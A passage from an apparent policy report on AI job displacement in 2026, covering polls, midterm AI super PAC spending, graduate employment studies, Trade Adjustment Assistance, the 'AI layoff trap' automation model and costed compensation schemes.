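The study also covers speeches rather than laws, and includes only parliaments with usable records. Speeches about AI and work were still rare, though their share of all speeches roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The larger gap for professional jobs is that the study covers Congress but not state legislatures, even though US states control licensing, so it would not include a dispute such as the one over New York's chatbot bill.

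### What voters want when they hear about job losses

Voters are more worried than these speeches suggest. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who received no message about AI, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

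The other participants read a statement by an invented politician who promised new jobs, warned of job losses and worse conditions, or gave both sides. The warning raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. But the warning did not increase support for redistribution or regulation more than the other statements did.

Participants could then sign one of three petitions, or none. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. The paper concludes that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but the results don't support so broad a claim, because the warning, which is the message a union would send, had no detectable effect.

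The result would still disappoint the union. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did so on the petition website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy views. One message from a fictional politician is a weak test of what years of campaigning or a colleague's redundancy would do. The survey is also two years old.

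Money may not satisfy the people who do object. For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. Only 26 per cent valued work mainly for pay and benefits. People who expected AI to harm their industry were more pessimistic about politics, and this link was strongest among those who valued work for other reasons. The offer was hypothetical and Google DeepMind supported the survey, but the answers suggest that some workers would rather keep AI out than take a payment, and that this preference is nearly as common among manual workers as among office workers.

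By autumn 2026, concern about AI in the United States crossed party lines. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation, including 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

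Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

Democrats' lead on AI depends on how pollsters ask. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42 per cent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 per cent thought Republicans would. In Labow's poll, 23 per cent chose Democrats, 21 per cent chose Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, so its figures probably include many people with only a slight preference.

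None of these polls asked whether people would pay a lawyer for something a chatbot could do. Someone can want the government to protect workers and still use the cheaper service, as many Uber riders presumably did.

### American parties and unions in 2026

President Trump opposed slowing AI development, arguing that this would give China an advantage. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and state governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

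A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for professionals, because voters may be objecting to noise, higher electricity prices or a tax break. Hall's review of state legislation found that most bills about AI and work dealt with monitoring employees or with automated hiring and firing, not mass displacement.

Unions have opposed automation more directly, but mostly on behalf of drivers, dockworkers and others whose jobs are unlike the ones chatbots threaten. Leicht points out that barriers to AI would appeal to unions even though their members are less exposed. A service workers' union and a bar association could both support a rule requiring human approval, but they would have less in common if a law firm wanted to replace its secretaries with AI.

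### Two AI-funded campaigns

AI money in the 2026 elections came mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of the two, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

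Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest fight between the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, but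 she lost to the Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races backed losers. But spending may still influence the winners of safe seats, so the groups' money was not necessarily all wasted.

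The $200 million campaign for California's Proposition 22 cost two and a half times what AI super PACs spent on those 68 seats. The ride-hail companies asked voters to approve one rule that their business depended on, and their riders would notice if the service became more expensive or disappeared. The AI networks spent their money on candidates who would vote on hundreds of subjects, and in the Bores race they spent against each other.

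Leading the Future's main goal, a national law on AI, resembles Uber's method of asking a state to overrule its cities. Such a law could remove state rules written specifically for AI, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, but it might leave older laws against unlicensed practice in force because those apply to anyone. In that case, AI companies that want to give legal advice directly would still have to fight each state's bar.

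### What would prove the forecasters wrong

Leicht expects both parties to treat AI job losses as a wedge issue, which a party uses to divide voters so that most end up on its side. Democrats can blame Silicon Valley billionaires who support Republicans, while Republicans can present themselves as defenders of jobs against global and technological change. He also expects both to avoid outright barriers to AI, since Republicans need their allies in the technology industry and Democrats don't want to look hostile to progress.

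The Democrats' 2026 advertisements suggest that they worry less about that label than he thought. The parties could also compete over the issue while offering much the same remedies, which would not be a partisan split. Hall's review found early signs that their remedies differ. Democratic state legislators wanted limits on surveillance and automated decisions, while Republicans preferred collecting data and planning for the workforce. A forecast of a partisan split would be wrong if most members of both parties voted for the same limits on AI at work, or if neither party said much about jobs and AI in the 2028 campaign.

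In his May 2026 Free Systems essay, Hall argued that a real backlash had not begun. He means concrete demands for punitive policies, not just anxiety in polls. He expects it to start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary but bases it on recent estimates, which suggest that each point of extra unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about a point. A two-point drop in vote share would have been enough to change the result in 2024.

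Hall uses "jobless prosperity" to mean an economy that grows quickly while people lose their jobs. Displaced workers would watch others get richer, whereas in a recession the rich lose money too. He thinks these workers would then demand bans on AI in particular industries and a right to refuse automation, which go well beyond the payments and shorter work weeks that AI companies have proposed. People whose jobs were safe might join them after seeing friends or children lose work.

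Hall's forecast would be wrong if unemployment rose by two percentage points, people blamed AI, and they still asked for nothing harsher than retraining. It would also be wrong if punitive national limits on AI at work came well before any such rise. The votes against data centres come close to meeting this second condition, though Hall had already noted the argument that opposition to data centres is mostly about local nuisance.

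A two-point rise in national unemployment may turn the general public against AI, but an organised occupation can win protection long before that. Drivers helped to keep Waymo out of New York and Massachusetts without waiting for unemployment to rise, because they were organised and the service still needed permission. Lawyers could do the same, but programmers might have to wait until the public turns against AI.

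The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be an early test of the partisan forecast. Trump can veto a bill that only Democrats support, so any serious limit on AI at work will need Republican votes. Republican members will have to choose between the president and the 61 per cent of their party's supporters who want more regulation.

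## Paying workers who lose professional work to AI

Call-centre staff are among the first office workers whose numbers have fallen as AI has spread. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarterly readings without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

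In middle-income countries, other office work kept growing, but few former call-centre workers got the better-paid jobs. Only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Employment figures would not show that loss of pay, just as they did not show the losses of taxi drivers who kept driving.

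It is less certain how much of this AI caused. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may be making labour easier to trade between countries by helping people work across languages. A call-centre worker in Ohio may therefore have lost a job to a worker in Manila who uses AI, and a compensation scheme would have to decide whether that counts as losing work to AI.

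### The dispute over young professionals

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were mostly in occupations where AI automates tasks.

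The three economists call these findings early indicators, not causal estimates. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI, and the payroll data show a larger gap than national surveys do.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares graduates by how exposed the usual jobs for their college major were to generative AI. The exposure scores use job patterns from before the technology spread, so later changes in hiring could not affect them. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed new graduates, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

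Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment figures from the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

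These results can all be true. A law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss appears in earnings and not in the unemployment rate. An average for all graduates can also hide weak results in a few majors. But there is real disagreement over AI's role. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak market for college-educated workers, and Fortune (2026) quoted the Yale Budget Lab's April finding that the labour market "largely reflects stability".

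Employers announced 75,321 US job cuts in November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October, and blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives 142,393 AI-related cuts for the year so far, 21 per cent of the total. But total cuts for the year so far were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so AI's share has grown partly because other cuts have fallen.

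### A register, a price and a trip to tax

Governments could compensate taxi owners because they had a register of licence holders, a market price for each licence and trips on which to charge a levy. To compensate professionals who lose work to AI, they would have only poor substitutes for all three.

Nobody keeps a register of people who lost work to AI, and estimates of their number vary widely. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That would be almost 5 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. Employers announced 214,218 AI-related cuts over the same period, less than a twentieth as many. The survey figure depends on what about 38 people believed about why they lost their jobs, and the employers' figure omits any dismissals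 they did not announce or did not attribute to AI.

Tying payments to the reasons given for dismissals would make those reasons even less reliable. An employer that had to pay a charge for each AI-related dismissal would blame the economy instead. If the government paid extra benefits to workers displaced by AI, employer and worker could both gain by blaming AI. Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast say that a company's plan should name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). A compensation office could require that too, but it would still have to judge whether the software did that work after the dismissals.

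Lawyers and doctors at least appear on a professional register. The register lists who may practise but does not record whose hours have fallen, so a lawyer remains on it even when their firm needs fewer drafters.

A lost job has no sale price, so the best available measure of the loss is the difference between the worker's old and new pay, which a tax office can calculate. This understates the loss for someone who was about to be promoted and overstates it for someone whose employer would have closed anyway.

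Taxi regulators could put a levy on each trip because a trip is easy to define and companies already had to record it. Chatbot requests have no standard size, since one may produce a birthday greeting and another a 40-page contract. Companies can also run downloadable models on their own machines, where no provider records the use. AI companies' revenue is easier to tax, but a revenue tax would also miss companies that run their own models.

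#### Why an unfilled junior post has no claimant

Suppose a law firm used to choose 20 trainees a year from 400 applicants, and AI now lets it manage with 12. The firm turns down 388 people, 380 of whom it would have rejected anyway, and neither the firm nor the applicants can say which eight would have got in. Paying all 388 for a lost job would give 98 per cent of the money to people the firm would never have hired. Dividing eight trainees' salaries among all 388 would give each about 2 per cent of a salary, which would hardly help those who needed it.

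Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), one of 50 finalists in a contest for 12 acting engagements won £100 because a theatre manager had not given her a proper opportunity to compete. But she was a known finalist and the manager had broken a contract with her, whereas the law firm promised its applicants nothing. Its missing posts have also harmed students who chose another career before applying, and no list identifies those students.

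A taxi owner's loss was easy to see because the owner already held a medallion. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that employers adjust to AI mainly by hiring less, much of the harm falls on people who have not yet been hired, and their losses are harder to see.

### What happened when the US paid displaced workers

The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. The government thus built its own register of eligible workers one workplace at a time. Approval gave the whole group access to retraining and to income support beyond ordinary unemployment benefits.

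Evaluators have disagreed about whether the programme helped. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica matched participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefit in the same areas. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. Some of this gap came from time spent training instead of working, and participants may have had worse prospects from the start because their whole industry was shrinking.

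*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares workers whose petitions were approved with those whose petitions were rejected, using Census Bureau records on 300,000 people. Hyman relied on the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and that groups were assigned to investigators almost at random. Approval raised a worker's earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. The study deserves more weight because its design better accounts for differences between participants and other unemployed people.

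TAA also offered wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who take a lower-paid job. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, provided the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. An eligible worker whose pay fell from $56,000 to $46,000 would get $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) used the age limit to test the scheme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. They compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those eligible for the insurance went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They calculated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on benefits. A randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s was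 less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75 per cent of their lost earnings if they found full-time work within about six months, but raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points.

Congress let TAA's authority lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers, though those already certified could keep their benefits. The lapse also ended wage insurance for newly displaced workers. A revived version could help a 52-year-old paralegal who takes a job at a lower salary. It would not help a graduate who has no previous salary to insure, and the $50,000 limit would exclude many lawyers and programmers even after a severe pay cut.

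### The AI layoff trap

Compensation pays for harm after it has happened. In March 2026 the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argued in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies may also replace more workers than is good for the companies themselves. When a company automates a job, it keeps all the savings in wages. But the worker it replaced then spends less at many companies, so the company's rivals bear most of the loss in sales.

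The model has *N* identical firms. Let *s* be the saving when AI takes over a task, *d* the customer spending that disappears as a result, and *k* a measure of how quickly it becomes harder to fit AI into the work. Each firm bears only *d*/*N* of the lost spending, so it automates a share *a* of its tasks, where

*a* = (*s* − *d*/*N*) / *k*

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

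*a* = (*s* − *d*) / *k*

In an invented industry of ten firms, a task costs $100 in wages or $40 with AI, so *s* is $60. Displaced workers recover half their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task removes $40 of spending (80 per cent of the $50 not recovered). The cost of adapting the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, so *k* is $100.

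A firm deciding alone counts $4 of lost sales and automates 56 per cent of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at 20 per cent. Compared with using no AI, each firm earns an average of $2 more per task at 20 per cent and $4.48 less at 56 per cent. Even a firm that knew this would lose another $6.48 per task by going back to 20 per cent alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still be shrinking its sales.

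#### Why basic income and profit taxes leave the incentive alone

In the model, a basic income pays everybody the same amount whether or not they have a job. People spend more, and every firm's profits rise. But automating one more task still saves $60 and costs the firm $4 in sales, so each firm makes the same choice as before.

A tax on capital income fails to stop firms from automating for a similar reason. If automating a task adds $10 to profit, a 30 per cent tax still leaves the firm $7 better off.

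Payments made only to displaced workers change the result because they replace lost spending. If wage insurance raised the share of pay that workers recover from half to three-quarters, *d* would fall to $20. Firms would automate 58 per cent of tasks and the joint optimum would rise to 40 per cent, so the gap would halve from 36 points to 18. This would happen because each firm's layoffs would do less harm to other firms, not because firms would automate less.

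A $36 charge on each automated task would close the gap completely, because $36 of the $40 loss falls on rivals. This is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm a decision does to others. According to one version of the abstract, only such a tax could solve the problem. The newsletter Unpopular Front quotes a version in which the tax can solve the problem but is not described as the only solution.

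#### What the result depends on

The model describes one industry over one period. It assumes that firms have no foreign competitors and cannot make binding agreements to limit automation. Its most important assumption is that displaced workers do not recover their full income. If they moved to jobs that paid as well, *d* would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little.

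The main objection is that money saved on wages goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, and they can spend or invest it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the behavioural economist Alex Imas explored a related model in which automation shrinks the whole economy. Output dropped by nearly half when labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 5 and owners wanted few additional goods. He thought those conditions too extreme to expect, because people keep finding new things to want, investment can absorb savings and governments would step in. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht similarly argued against an earlier story of collapse, saying that when AI makes some work cheap, other prices and wages shift too, and people find work where they still have a comparative advantage.

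Neither was answering Falk and Tsoukalas, who make a more modest claim. In their model, firms can automate too much while the economy still grows. They also found that the gap narrows when owners spend part of their profits, but closes only if owners spend enough to replace what workers no longer can. The objection therefore weakens their case without refuting it. How much it weakens the case depends on how much owners spend, which Falk and Tsoukalas assume rather than measure.

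The newsletter Forward Future accepts that the trap exists but blames the basic-income result on a flawed assumption. The result depends on the model treating the payment as a fixed addition to spending, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying it to every kind of basic income. A payment can also be worth making because it helps the people who receive it, even if it doesn't change any firm's behaviour.

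### Who would pay and who would qualify

Leading AI companies have said they expect to pay more tax. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the response would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI proposed in 2026 that governments rely more on taxing capital, by taxing the investment gains of the wealthiest more heavily, raising more from company profits, or aiming "targeted measures" at lasting returns from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) quotes both. Most of OpenAI's suggestions would tax investors and companies in every industry, while Amodei suggested that AI companies might be taxed specifically.

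Both companies have also published longer lists of policy ideas. Anthropic's, from October 2025, included taxes on computing power or tokens (the small units of text AI companies use to measure usage), a version of TAA for people displaced by AI, and national funds that hold stakes in AI. Anthropic offered these as ideas to study, not commitments. OpenAI's list included a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in AI's growth.

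| Proposal | Who pays | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | AI providers at first, then probably their customers | Whoever the government chooses |
| Higher corporate income tax | Companies that make a profit, whether or not they use AI | Whoever the government chooses |
| Public equity stake | AI companies' shareholders if they give up shares, taxpayers if the state buys them | Usually every citizen |
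| Wage insurance | Taxpayers, or whoever pays an earmarked levy | People who lose a job and take one that pays less |
| TAA for AI | Taxpayers, or whoever pays an earmarked levy | Groups whose layoffs an official attributes to AI |

A tax on AI tokens would charge a doctor who dictates notes to an AI system as much as a company that replaces its clerks, if both used the same number of tokens. The Pigouvian tax in the layoff model would charge only the company. To apply it, officials would have to work out from payroll and purchasing records which tasks people used to do. Falk and Tsoukalas think this is feasible, though they admit that a country acting alone might drive the automation abroad.

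Profits may arrive too late to cover workers' earliest losses. Uber ran at a loss for years while taxi owners were losing money, so an income tax on Uber would have raised little for them. Jackson and Kanik find a related problem in a model where one company controls AI. At first, the company's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, such as legal clerks and routine coders. A profit tax alone can't make up those losses, so the government also has to tax the people with the skills needed to build AI, whose wages are rising. Later, profits grow enough for a profit tax to cover the losses by itself.

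The tax rate on AI's builders also depends on what replaced workers are promised. Jackson and Kanik find that if the aim is to keep those workers at their old standard of living in a competitive AI market, the rate first rises and then falls, as AI makes the economy richer. If the workers are instead promised their share of a growing economy, the rate has to keep rising.

Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Alaska's, to a tax on AI companies because he expects it to discourage investment less. A fund also avoids having to decide who lost work to AI, so it would reach would-be trainees whom nobody hired. But a $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would give each of about 260 million American adults only about $150 a year, whether or not they had lost work.

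Wage insurance would concentrate money on people who had lost pay, and if it covered every displaced worker, nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. That makes it the most practical of these schemes for people who already have a career. Covering every displaced worker would cost more than covering only those displaced by AI, and people who found no new job would need other help. Politicians have shown little interest in compensation so far. It made up 2.3 per cent of the responses they favoured in parliamentary speeches about AI and work.

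### The bill for a million workers

Suppose a million people who earned $80,000 a year lose their jobs to AI, 60 per cent of them find new work at $60,000, and the rest find none. If a government replaces half of their lost pay, those who find work lose $20,000 a year and receive $10,000, while those who find none lose $80,000 and receive $40,000.

600,000 × $10,000 + 400,000 × $40,000 = $22 billion a year

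If AI companies' taxable sales in the country come to $200 billion a year, a levy of 11 per cent would cover it. The sales figure is an assumption, like the others, and with sales of $100 billion the levy would have to be 22 per cent. The result depends just as heavily on how many people find work:

| Share who find work at $60,000 | Yearly cost | Levy on $200 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | $10 billion | 5% |
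| 60 per cent | $22 billion | 11% |
| None | $40 billion | 20% |

These figures leave out administrative costs and any savings from replacing ordinary unemployment benefit with these payments. They also depend on customers buying as much AI as before. If the levy reduced taxable sales by a tenth, the rate would have to rise to 12.2 per cent.

A million is also the number of people receiving payments at any one time, not the total who lose their jobs over the years. If another million lost their jobs each year and payments lasted two years, the scheme would soon support two million people, which would cost $44 billion and require a levy of 22 per cent. Unlike the Australian taxi levies, which paid off a fixed debt, a levy on AI revenue would have to cover new claims every year. If competition halved the price of AI and use grew by only half, that revenue would fall by a quarter even as AI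 took over more work.
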